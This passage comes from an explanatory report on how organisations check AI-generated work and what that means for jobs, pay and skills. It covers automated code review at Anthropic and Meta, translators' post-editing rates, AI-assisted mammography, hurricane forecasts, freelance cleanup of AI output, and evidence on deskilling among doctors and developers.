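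Anthropic is describing a product it sells, and without a comparison group nobody can tell whether the new review process caused the improvement. If the number of changes had exactly doubled and the share reverted had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would still have risen by 20%. The revert count also includes only faults that someone noticed and chose to undo. It leaves out security holes nobody has found, code that will be hard to maintain, and bugs the team fixed with another change or avoided by switching a feature off. There had also been less time to find faults in the September changes than in the June ones.

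Still, the volume of code gives Anthropic an obvious reason to want people to read less of it. In the company's main code repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, the number of changes merged each day rose from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September. At 15 minutes each, human review would have taken about 625 hours a day in May and more than 7,500 in September, which is full-time work for more than 900 people.

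Being able to undo mistakes quickly also makes human review less valuable. In the earlier example, where one draft in fifty is wrong, checking a draft prevents an average loss of $12. If a quick rollback cuts the cost of an error from $1,000 to $100, the check prevents an average loss of only $1.20.

### How Meta decides which changes need a person

Meta has published more detail about a similar system, RADAR. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that monthly changes per developer rose 51% over a year and the average change roughly doubled in size. Each developer therefore produced about three times as much code, and a growing share of changes waited more than a day for review.

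RADAR first checks where a change came from. If a program makes the same mechanical edit everywhere, people can approve the program once and let all its changes through. If an AI agent writes code from a standard set of instructions, those instructions must have gone at least 60 days without causing a production incident (a fault that affects Meta's running services), and must have a low rate of reverts and human rejections.

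A statistical model then scores how likely the change is to cause an incident. Changes from AI instructions with a good safety record can go through RADAR if they are among the safest 50% by this score. The cutoff is the safest 20% for other AI sources and, by default, the safest 5% for code that people write. Finally, an AI reviewer reads the change. It must classify every part as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10, or the change goes to a person. For some human-written code, RADAR only postpones the human review until after the change is live.

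RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. Median review time, including the wait for review, was 35% lower than with human reviewers.

These comparisons do not show that RADAR reviews code better than people do, because Meta gives it the changes least likely to cause trouble. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the 10% of changes with the highest risk scores include 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then cause incidents at about one-thirteenth of that group's rate, even if nobody reviewed them. Some of the fiftyfold difference must come from this selection. A fairer test would randomly assign eligible changes to RADAR or to a person.

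Meta can identify a large number of changes that rarely cause harm. Its experts examined the incidents that did occur and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. If so, human review of those changes would have taken time without preventing any incidents.

### The reviewers who remain

AI has so far made reviewing harder for most developers. Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). The table shows how respondents compared their reviewing now with their reviewing before AI-assisted coding.

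| Change since AI-assisted coding | Agree, or happens more | Disagree, or happens less |
|---|---|---|
| Review focuses more on design and intent | 71% | 14% |
| Pull requests are too large | 60% | 13% |
| More effort goes into checking that a change solves the right problem | 56% | 15% |
| Keeping up with the volume is harder | 56% | 22% |
| Review is more mentally draining | 56% | 24% |
| Authors cannot explain their changes | 49% | 26% |
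| Reviews are less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |

One developer said of colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". This describes nominal review, and the last row suggests that work pressure is making it more common.

Only about 9% of the people invited answered the survey, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply. METR (2026) warns, about its own survey of AI users, that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. But other surveys also find that reviewers' time is short. In a vendor-sponsored LeadDev survey of 377 respondents, 45% called review capacity the main bottleneck.

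Most of the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed said using AI to review code made their reviews better and faster, but those who used it found it slightly harder to keep up than those who did not. Heavy workloads may have led them to adopt it.

*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) reports similar evidence from open-source projects. Maintainers who began using GitHub's Copilot Reviewer reviewed about 10% more pull requests than those who had not yet adopted it, with 14% more comments on each. With the AI reviewer, pull requests from people were merged slightly faster, but those from automated accounts, most of which ran simple rule-based programs rather than AI agents, took longer. Maintainers chose when to adopt the tool, so growing projects may have been more likely to use it.

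These results are compatible with those from Anthropic and Meta, where an AI check can replace human approval. On the open-source projects, a person still made every final decision, so AI review added comments to read without removing a human step. Newman and colleagues also cite a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. Review work doubled too, and AI review largely replaced human review. AI checking therefore seems to save people time mainly when a company stops requiring them to check as well.

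Many reviewers are reluctant to take that step. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that 61.1% wanted more evidence before approving an AI-written change than before approving a human-written one. If they were still unsure at the end of a review, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. They were also more likely to rewrite part of a complicated change to check it if AI had written it, which removes some of the advantage of checking work over producing it.

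Reviewers want this evidence partly because they can no longer assume that the author understands the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same survey that reviewers are more willing to examine an AI-written change if its author explains it, has tested it, and will take responsibility for it afterwards. The paper also summarises an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than human-written code. Asking authors to explain and test their changes more thoroughly may save reviewers time, but it moves some of the human checking to the authors.

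### A backlog of security flaws

AI can also find problems faster than people deal with them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of security flaws that its AI has found in other organisations' software. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers and another 217, about 4% of the total, that were marked as fixed.

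These figures measure a shortage of time for fixing flaws as well as for checking them. A maintainer has to confirm that a flaw is real, then write, test and release a fix. The ledger does not show how long each step takes, and AI can help with all of them. It does show that producing more findings brings little benefit until someone has time to act on them.

When checking takes up too much time, an organisation may accept less work instead of hiring more checkers. Xu and colleagues recount that in January 2026 the open-source project cURL stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws, because low-quality AI-written reports were taking up its maintainers' time and contained few real problems. Other projects have set rules for AI contributions. A study cited by Rahman and colleagues found such policies at 118 of 1,000 popular projects, and 74% of the policies required human involvement.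 A shortage of checkers therefore does not always create paid work for them, especially at projects that rely on volunteers.

### What people still check

Anthropic and Meta first removed human checks from changes that machines can test and engineers can quickly undo. The remaining human checks mostly concern mistakes that would do serious harm or questions that no test can settle. Meta does not let RADAR approve code covered by American financial-reporting law, and its AI reviewer refers changes to a person when they alter business rules in a way that needs human judgment. Developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues increasingly ask whether a change solves the right problem, which means finding out what somebody wanted. Reviewers also want to know who will be responsible for the code if it fails.

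Much professional work lacks the safeguards that let software companies skip some human checks. A company cannot try out a supply contract on its employees for a week, or undo it after the other side has signed. Lawyers may therefore keep checking individual contracts longer than programmers keep reading individual code changes. But a decision about what a client wants can apply to many contracts. If a lawyer establishes that her client can tolerate two weeks' delay, an AI system can check a thousand drafts against that limit without asking her again.

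## What has happened to jobs and pay where people check machine output?

Translators were paid to correct machine drafts years before language models could write a contract, so their trade has the longest record of what happens when work shifts from producing to checking. Radiologists, weather forecasters and freelance illustrators have more recent experience of this shift. The evidence rarely covers vacancies, employment and wages together, and one is a poor guide to the others because a trade can advertise more checking jobs while employing fewer people, or keep its people and pay them less.

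### Translators who correct machines

In post-editing, a translator checks a machine's draft against the original text and corrects it. For *Lost in compensation* (2025), Girletti and Lefer surveyed 370 freelance translators in Belgium and Switzerland about their rates. The table shows the average rates agencies paid the Belgian freelancers, with the number of respondents for each in brackets. Revision means checking another person's translation.

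| Service | Per word | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | €0.10 (90) | €35.40 (5) |
| Post-editing | €0.06 (40) | €33.04 (7) |
| Revision | €0.03 (31) | €37.94 (38) |

Agencies pay about 40% less per word for post-editing than for translation. Someone who earns €40 an hour by translating 400 words would have to post-edit 667 words in that hour to earn the same. Hourly rates for the two are close, which suggests that agencies value an hour of checking about as much as an hour of translating but expect more words from it. However, very few people reported hourly rates for either.

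How translators are paid determines who bears the risk of a bad machine draft. Most of the freelancers thought an hourly rate suited post-editing best because it accounts for the quality of the draft. But Belgian agencies paid by the word in 63 of the 79 post-editing arrangements the freelancers described. Under per-word pay, a translator spends longer on a poor draft for the same fee.

Some pay cuts have been much larger than 40%. In the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, says one big agency paid $5 per minute of video for translation and now pays $1.50 for post-editing. He would have to work more than three times as fast to earn as much per hour. Mark Rawson, a translator in Taiwan, says checking a machine translation thoroughly is two or three times harder than translating, for half the pay. These are individual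 accounts, but they show how low rates can weaken checking, because a translator who hurries to keep up their hourly income will probably miss more errors.

Translators earn more when they sell directly to clients. Swiss freelancers charged direct clients an average of €99 an hour for post-editing, while Swiss agencies paid about €53. Only six people reported the agency rate, and the gap may exist because direct clients bring harder texts or hire better translators. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes a market that seems to be splitting between premium work, where good translators are in demand, and poorly paid post-editing on translation platforms.

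Lower prices can increase the amount of work. In 2023, Slow Boring's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* reported that machine translation with a human check cost about 40% less than conventional translation, and that customers responded by translating more documents. At that discount, customers have to order 67% more words to spend as much as before. According to Convoco, revenue in the American translation industry grew about 10% between 2012 and 2021, from $33.5 billion to $37 billion. If those figures are not adjusted for inflation, revenue grew less than consumer prices did.

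### Fewer translators, for several possible reasons

Employment has fallen too. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local US labour markets after Google Translate became available as an app in 2010, and found that translator employment did worse where people used the app more. The Financial Times reports that translators' and interpreters' share of American employment is now almost 20% below its peak, and that their typical wage is, for the first time, consistently below the average for the whole economy.

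Freelancers' earnings depend on how much work they get as well as on the rate. *AI and Jobs* (2023) compared translators on an online platform with similar freelancers in construction design, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The translators' earnings from translation jobs fell by 29.7% relative to the designers' earnings. The translators also accepted fewer jobs, so the fall in earnings does not show how much the pay for each job changed.

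AI is unlikely to explain all of this. The American statistics combine translators with interpreters, who do different work, and translators' relative pay began to decline around 2010, long before language models. Swiss freelancers complain of competition from translators abroad who charge much less. Survey results are also mixed. Girletti and Lefer cite two surveys from 2024. The European Language Industry Survey recorded an overall fall in freelancers' prices and activity for the first time, but in the other survey about 70% of respondents said their rates had risen or held steady.

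These figures show that the growth of post-editing has not made up for the loss of other translation work, though none of them separates people who post-edit from people who translate. Post-editing is still a minority of the work in some places. Bowker and Rodrigues (2026), in *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, cite a British survey in which it made up 23.5% of translators' work on average. In their own survey of mostly experienced Quebec translators, 29.4% were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI. Canada's Translation Bureau, a major employer, plans to cut a quarter of its workforce by 2030.

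Post-editing may be temporary. The Financial Times has been told that more companies are dropping the human check because they are satisfied with what the machine produces. In an abstract in the European Association for Machine Translation's *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference*, one system's developers report that 70% to 98% of text segments in an industrial benchmark were ready to publish without post-editing. Even at 98%, a document of 500 segments would contain ten that need work, and somebody would have to find them. Whether a customer pays for that depends on how much a mistake would cost, which is usually much less for a subtitle than for a contract.

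### AI as the second reader of mammograms

In many European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, so the second reader is already a paid human check on the first. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over most of that second reading by randomly assigning women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. According to Lund University, software in the AI group gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for them.

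*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the examinations in the AI group were each read by one radiologist instead of two. This accounts for nearly all of the 44% reduction in readings that the trial measured. If nine women in ten need one reading and the tenth needs two, the average is 1.1 readings instead of 2, a 45% reduction.

| Result per 1,000 women screened | Double reading | Reading with AI |
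|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The figures for cancers found at screening come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and those for cancers between screenings come from ReachMD's *AI-Supported Mammography Met Noninferiority For Interval Cancers* (2026). Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. Cancers that appear between screenings are an important second measure because they include those the readers missed. The rate of these cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the difference could be due to chance, and the trial was designed to show only that AI support was not appreciably worse. The ASCO Post reports that specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so AI did not lead radiologists to raise more false alarms among healthy women.

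In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers did worse with AI than without it on cancers that the AI had not marked. Such cases are rarer in ordinary screening, where AI can help radiologists find more cancers than it leads them to miss.

Reading with AI found about 5.7 cancers per 1,000 human readings, compared with about 2.5 for double reading. A programme that adopted the system would need to screen 79% more women to give its radiologists as many readings as before. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, notes that guidelines now also recommend screening for women in their late forties and early seventies. Extending a programme from ages 50–69 to ages 45–74 would add roughly 50% more women, but radiologists would still have about 16% fewer readings than before AI.

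That does not necessarily put radiologists out of work, because screening programmes are short of them and they have other duties. The trial did not measure employment or pay, but it shows that a health service with too few expert checkers can respond by requiring fewer checks instead of paying more for each one.

### The forecaster and the hurricane model

Few people who check machine output can have their contribution measured as precisely as hurricane forecasters can. At the US National Hurricane Center, forecasters study the output of several computer models before issuing the official forecast. After the storm, anyone can compare the official forecast and each model's forecast with the storm's actual track. If the official forecast was off by 200 miles and the best model by 220, the forecasters improved on that model by 20 miles.

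Michael Lowry, in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), found that Google DeepMind's model had predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts in 2026 through September 6, by up to 30% at five days. It roughly matched the official forecasts on storm strength. On these figures, anyone who wanted only a storm's path would have done better using the model's forecast unedited.

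Part of a single season is a small sample, and the best model is easier to identify afterwards than beforehand. Forecasters who blend several models lose some accuracy in years when the best model does well, but they are less exposed if one model fails. They also decide when to issue warnings. More accurate track forecasts inform that decision, but forecasters still have to weigh the harm of a false alarm against that of a late evacuation.

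The forecasters still issue the official forecast, although they have lost their advantage in predicting the track. Their wages are a poor test of what the market would pay them to authorise it, because they are federal employees and a government pay scale doesn't fall when a model improves.

### Cleaning up after AI

AI has also created some new paid work. Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (2026) summarises figures that platforms gave the Guardian. On Freelancer.com, listings for correcting AI-generated work rose 87% between August 2025 and June 2026, to 10,760. Upwork reported that jobs fixing AI output rose 70% over a year. Graphic design was the largest category on Freelancer.com, followed by video editing, proofreading and content writing.

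These counts of advertisements do not measure how many people found work or what they earned, and a count based on phrases such as "AI error" may partly reflect clients' growing habit of mentioning AI. Most of the advertised work is also closer to repair than to verification, because the client already knows something is wrong. Advertisements for checking alone are rarer. In *AI's getting the blame for job cuts* (2026), a promotional post, Freelancer said clients had posted about 350 jobs for verifying and overseeing AI output in the previous month, about the same as the month before.

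Freelancers complain that clients offer too little. Todd Van Linda, an illustrator in Florida, turned down about $500 to repair 13 to 15 AI-generated pictures for a children's book. The client expected each picture to take 15 minutes. At that speed, the job would have paid at least $133 an hour, about twice Van Linda's usual $65. But another freelancer spent two to three hours on each picture in an AI-generated tarot deck, and at that pace the book would have paid less than $20 an hour. The client apparently underestimated how long the repairs would take, rather than what an illustrator's hour is worth.

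Writers face the same assumption. Willison (2025) quotes a copywriter who now edits AI drafts at a steep discount because, as clients see it, "most of the work is already done". The discount is reasonable when the remaining errors are quick to find and fix. But when fixing a draft takes as long as writing a new one, the draft has saved no work, and the discount means the editor earns less for the same amount of work.

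Low offers may also come from a weak overall freelance market. Projects on Freelancer.com attracted an average of 54 bids each in 2025, up 8% from 2024. Project postings on Upwork fell by about 9% in 2025, with declines in 11 of 12 categories, according to an analysis cited in The Financial Express' *How artificial intelligence is dismantling the freelancer economy's lower rungs*. AI probably caused some of that fall, but clients can offer little for any kind of work when dozens of people want it.

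### Experts who grade models

AI companies pay better for some checking. They hire lawyers, doctors, programmers and other specialists to grade their models' output, and Business Insider has reported a rate of $280 per task. How good that rate is depends on how long the task takes. Expert review in OpenAI's GDPval study cost an average of about $47 an hour, and at that rate $280 would pay for almost six hours.

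The graders' prospects depend on how companies use these grades. An expert whose grades train a reward model is helping to build an automatic substitute for her own opinion, which is the clearest example of what Catalini and colleagues call the codifier's curse. Companies also use grades to measure how good a new model is, and they need new grades for each model unless they have an answer key or trust an AI judge.

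AI judges are already competitive with human experts at checking some kinds of work. Zeinali and colleagues used an AI judge on the GDPval tasks, and it agreed with human experts about as often as the experts in the original study had agreed with each other. The sample was small, but a company would need a good reason to pay an expert for every such comparison.

Grading could still last as an occupation if companies keep moving to harder tasks, but the specialists they need would change. A lawyer who grades simple contracts this year may find that next year's work is in mergers or chemistry. Grading therefore looks more like a series of short-term jobs than a career, even if total spending on it grows.

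### Checking that nobody pays for

More work to check does not always mean more paid checkers. arXiv, where researchers post papers before journal review, relies on volunteer moderators to decide whether submissions are suitable, but does not ask them to confirm the results. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), arXiv reported that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363, and that moderators were seeing more thin papers on narrow subjects. From October 1, it limited each submitter to two papers a month.

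The cap rations the moderators' time but does not fund more of it. It limits how much each person submits, so the total can still grow if more people submit. Times Higher Education reported in November that submissions rose again in October, to 42,152. A repository that charged for moderation could hire more moderators, but it would exclude researchers who cannot pay.

The extra checking can fall on existing employees. Southern (2026), in *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers*, reports that Tobi Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, complained that employees pass on AI output without reviewing it and leave that work to their colleagues. If an employee spends an hour a day on this checking, it creates no vacancy and brings no extra pay, so it will not appear in labour statistics.

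### What employers advertise

Job advertisements give some evidence that employers want more human checks. HRTechEdge's *Upwork Report Shows Surge in “Human Oversight” Hiring* describes rising demand in September 2025 for quality assurance, translation and project management. Upwork attributed the rise to companies correcting poor AI output. In August 2025, Upwork ranked fact-checking eighth among the AI-related skills its clients hired for. Data labelling, data annotation and image annotation were also in the top ten, and much of that work produces training data for AI developers. Upwork earns money when companies hire freelancers, so it has an interest in reporting that AI work needs them.

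Employment figures show much less change. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) reports a survey in which about 90% of firms said AI had not affected how many people they employed over the past three years. A firm could give this answer even if it had moved staff from producing work to checking it, so the result doesn't show whether review work has grown.

The evidence on pay is mixed. PwC (2026) compares advertised salaries in "professionalised" occupations, a label that suggests jobs are becoming more expert, and "democratised" ones, which suggests they are becoming easier to enter. Since 2021, advertised salaries have grown 42% faster in the professionalised group, so if salaries in the democratised group had risen by 10%, those in the professionalised group would have risen by 14.2%. Employers may have changed which jobs they advertise, and neither group consists of people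 who check AI.

Research by Siddiq and Zhang, described in UCLA Anderson Review, found that the hiring advantage of Upwork freelancers with strong credentials and reputations had shrunk by 10.3% by early 2026, compared with before ChatGPT. In the work most exposed to AI, cheaper freelancers won 7.9% more contracts. One would expect the opposite if clients were looking for experienced people to catch AI's mistakes, but the data cover all kinds of freelance work, and the need for checkers could be growing in a small part of it.

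### Which predictions fit?

In translation and clean-up work, buyers set the price of checking by starting from the price of the whole job and subtracting for the work they think the machine has done. The value-of-a-check formula starts instead from the errors a person prevents, which can give a very different price. A translator who catches one wrong dosage in a medical leaflet may save the client a lot of money, but an agency that pays €0.06 a word will pay her the same as if the leaflet had been perfect.

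Translation fits the models in which AI puts a ceiling on pay, because a client can always publish the machine's draft unchecked. It fits Autor and Thompson's theory only in part. Machines took over the more expert task of working out how to convey the meaning, and the Financial Times reports that less experienced people are replacing translators who refuse to post-edit. In that case, the theory predicts lower wages and more employment, but American employment in translation has fallen. Perhaps customers did not want enough extra translation to raise employment, or machines also took over too much of the simpler work.

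Of the cases here, breast screening best fits the conditions under which Catalini and colleagues expect checkers to do well: errors do serious harm, experts are scarce and training takes years. But the programme in the trial used fewer human checks, and without data on radiologists' pay, we can't tell whether they earn more for the checks that remain. The prediction that experienced checkers will earn more as machine output grows may still be right in medicine or law, but translators' pay and hiring on Upwork are evidence against it.

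Some anecdotal evidence supports Gans and Goldfarb's argument that value moves to the tasks machines do badly, though here producers benefit more than checkers. Van Linda stopped accepting clean-up jobs in late 2025, and he says clients unhappy with their AI pictures have since hired him to draw new ones by hand.

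## Will people stay able to check if they stop doing the work?

The worry that too few people will be able to check AI work in future rests on four claims:

1. People learn to check work by doing it, and keep the skill by continuing to do it.
2. AI is taking over the work that beginners used to learn from.
3. The number of people who can check will therefore shrink.
4. The need for them will not shrink as fast.

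The fourth claim depends on how many errors AI checkers leave for people to find. The other claims concern questions that engineers already faced in automated factories.

### Control rooms in 1983

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) was the first paper to state the problem clearly, for people who run industrial plants and aircraft. Strauch, in a later paper with the same main title, credits it with foreseeing problems that went on to cause accidents.

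Engineers automate the normal running of a plant and leave an operator to take over when something goes wrong. Handling an unusual fault takes more skill than normal running, but the operator now gets less practice. Skills fade without use, and people learn to understand a plant only by controlling it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported concern that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skills. Operators of the most reliable systems almost never step in, so those systems may need the most spending on training.

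Bainbridge also noticed that workers whose jobs had been reduced to monitoring insisted on high pay as a mark of their old status. High pay for checkers is therefore weak evidence that they are still good at checking. The comparison with industrial plants has limits, since a plant operator may have only seconds to act, while a lawyer can look up what she has forgotten.

### The missing junior loop

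Catalini and colleagues turn the argument into an equation for a person's experience, S:

growth of S = a · T_e^γ · (T_m + σ·T_sim)^(1−γ) − φ·S

T_e is time spent studying, T_m is time spent on routine work, and T_sim is time spent on simulated practice. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how realistic the simulation is, and γ measures how much of the skill is theory. The last term is the experience that fades, and a is a constant.

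Suppose γ is 0.5 and a junior lawyer studies for 10 hours a week and drafts for 30. If AI takes over 27 of her drafting hours, she gains new experience at 32% of the old rate. With σ at 0.6, she would need 45 hours a week of simulated practice to make up the loss, more than the 27 hours AI has freed.

In the equation, time spent checking adds nothing to experience, so a junior who reviews AI drafts beside a senior lawyer and finds out which ones were wrong gains none. Catalini and colleagues argue that juniors learn which details matter by working alongside experts. That is plausible, but juniors might learn the same thing by reviewing drafts with experts.

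The codifier's curse affects people who already have the skill, whose recorded corrections train their replacements. In the model, each hour of expert judgment adds β to the knowledge in AI systems, where β depends on how much of the expert's work the firm's software captures.

Fewer juniors become experts, but AI also needs fewer experts for the kinds of case where earlier experts have recorded corrections, so the two effects partly offset each other. This doesn't help with new kinds of case, such as contracts under a law passed last month, because no one has recorded corrections for them.

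### Learning with AI help

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested the first claim on 52 software developers. Each had up to 35 minutes to learn an unfamiliar programming library by completing two tasks. Half could use a chatbot that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without using AI, on reading code, finding faults in it and understanding the library's concepts.

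Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports that developers who had used AI averaged 50% on a quiz, while those who hadn't averaged 67%. The gap is fairly large, at 0.74 standard deviations, and it was widest on questions about finding faults, the skill closest to checking. Developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own. Using AI did not clearly save developers time.

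How people used the chatbot seemed to matter. Those who had it write all their code averaged 39% on the quiz, those who repeatedly asked it to fix or verify their code averaged 24%, and those who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. But each group had only four to seven members, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been more likely to ask about concepts. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, and an hour with a new library is weak evidence of what people would learn during a year in a first job.

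Larger trials give mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews randomised trials by Barcaui, by Contractor and Reyes, and by teams led by Bastani, Liu and Kumar.

| Trial | What the AI did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani, about 1,000 school pupils | Answered mathematics questions freely | Later exam scores 17% lower |
| Bastani, same trial | Gave hints instead of solutions | No detectable loss |
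| Liu, 1,222 people | Gave solutions or hints on request | Later unaided work 0.42 standard deviations worse |
| Barcaui, 120 people | Acted as an unrestricted study aid | 11 percentage points lower on a test 45 days later |
| Contractor and Reyes, 211 people | Explained ideas or wrote text | Unaided test scores 0.27 standard deviations higher |
| Kumar, 968 people | Commented on people's own attempts at empathic conversation | Skill 0.98 standard deviations higher |

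People generally learned less when AI did the work for them and more when it explained things or commented on their own attempts. Fan cautions that none of the trials randomly assigned how much of the thinking people did themselves, so this is a likely but unproven explanation for the difference. Calculators also give some reason for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills, though a student using a calculator still has to decide what to calculate.

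An employer may not notice that a junior has stopped learning. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a puzzle experiment in which people scored higher while using AI than they did later without it. A manager who sees only a junior's finished work would overestimate what the junior can do without AI.

### Do experts lose the skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish clinics who started using AI that marks possible growths on the screen. They used it on some days and not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

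Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors were experts who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, and the AI was not the only thing that changed between them. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many examinations. Doctors may have hurried, but nobody recorded how long they spent looking. The patients also differed. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients were examined.

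Other results also fit poorly with a serious loss of skill. Advanced adenomas matter most, and the number found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower share than they had found before without it. AI may have made up for only part of the lost skill, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers called the study hypothesis-generating in their reply to letters about it.

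In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted those in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
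| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The less experienced doctors had gained more than a year of practice in the meantime, which could hide some loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for a small decline but probably not one as large as in Poland, although the two studies measured different outcomes.

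Pedersen and colleagues suggest the Polish decline may have been temporary, because those doctors were still using AI on other days. If so, the doctors had got used to waiting for the AI's marks but had not forgotten how to look. A hospital could correct that habit much more easily than it could replace lost expertise.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

The newest evidence on junior work comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied the American payroll company ADP's records of millions of workers up to June 2026. They found no sign that AI had displaced workers across the whole economy. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

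The 19% decline is relative to employment in less exposed jobs. If employment in those jobs had grown from 100 to 110, employment in the exposed jobs would have fallen from 100 to about 89. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) put the decline at 16% in an earlier version, which used data to September 2025. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and it appeared more in the number of jobs than in pay.

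Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these as early signs and do not claim that AI caused them. The gap narrows when they control for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. Other researchers disagree about the effect. Johnston and Makridis found that sectors more exposed to AI gained jobs up to 2024, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which Brynjolfsson directs. Tucker found that hiring of beginners fell right after ChatGPT appeared, but some of that decline may also have started earlier.

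Even if AI caused the whole gap, a shortage of checkers would develop slowly. Suppose people enter a profession at 25, can check others' work from 35, and retire at 65. If 19% fewer people enter each year, the number of qualified checkers stays the same for ten years and then falls by about 0.6% a year. If nobody enters, it falls by about 3.3% a year after those ten years. AI has improved so quickly that employers can hardly know what they will need checked in ten years. They may notice a shortage only after it has begun, when new entrants would still need ten years to become qualified checkers.

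### Teaching people to check

If checking can be taught separately, beginners may not need years of routine work. A trainer can plant errors in realistic drafts and show the learner which ones she missed. If a lawyer reviews 40 real drafts a week and one in 50 is faulty, she sees about 40 faulty drafts in a 50-week year, and may never find out about the ones she approved. If she reviewed training drafts at the same pace and half were faulty, she would see 40 faulty drafts in two weeks and learn whether she had judged each one correctly.

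Bainbridge recommended simulators because they let people practise on rare faults that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not. But nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and practice at recognising familiar faults does not prepare people for unfamiliar ones, so training also has to include general methods of working out what has gone wrong. Bainbridge also warned against making a live system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it, so firms that plant errors in real work should keep the number small.

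Planted errors are also limited as a way to preserve human work because a collection of faulty drafts with correct answers can train an AI checker too. People may need far fewer examples than a machine, but a firm that has built a large collection for its staff has done much of the work of automating the same checks.

AI tutors could also shorten training, perhaps compressing years of experience into months, according to MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a summary of Catalini's work. That is a hope rather than a measured result, though some evidence suggests that better practice tools help. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 54 people learning to program to one of three AI assistants. Those who had to write, run and debug their own code with an AI that withheld complete solutions improved more than those with an ordinary assistant.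 The trial tested programming, so it doesn't show how quickly AI could teach someone to check.

People who already have the skill can keep it through regular practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift. American rules already require something similar of airline pilots, who must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, in an aircraft or a simulator. However, Margondai and colleagues cite research in which pilots of automated aircraft largely kept their manual skills but got worse at following the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Checkers need those skills, so their practice should concentrate on diagnosis.

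In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose scheduled periods of work with the AI switched off. The loss in performance during these periods would depend on how much the AI helps. In the Norwegian trial, experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they would lose little. Less experienced doctors might find polyps in up to eight fewer patients per hundred. Employers would also have to enforce these periods. In a pilot study for the coding experiment, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway.

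### Who pays for the training?

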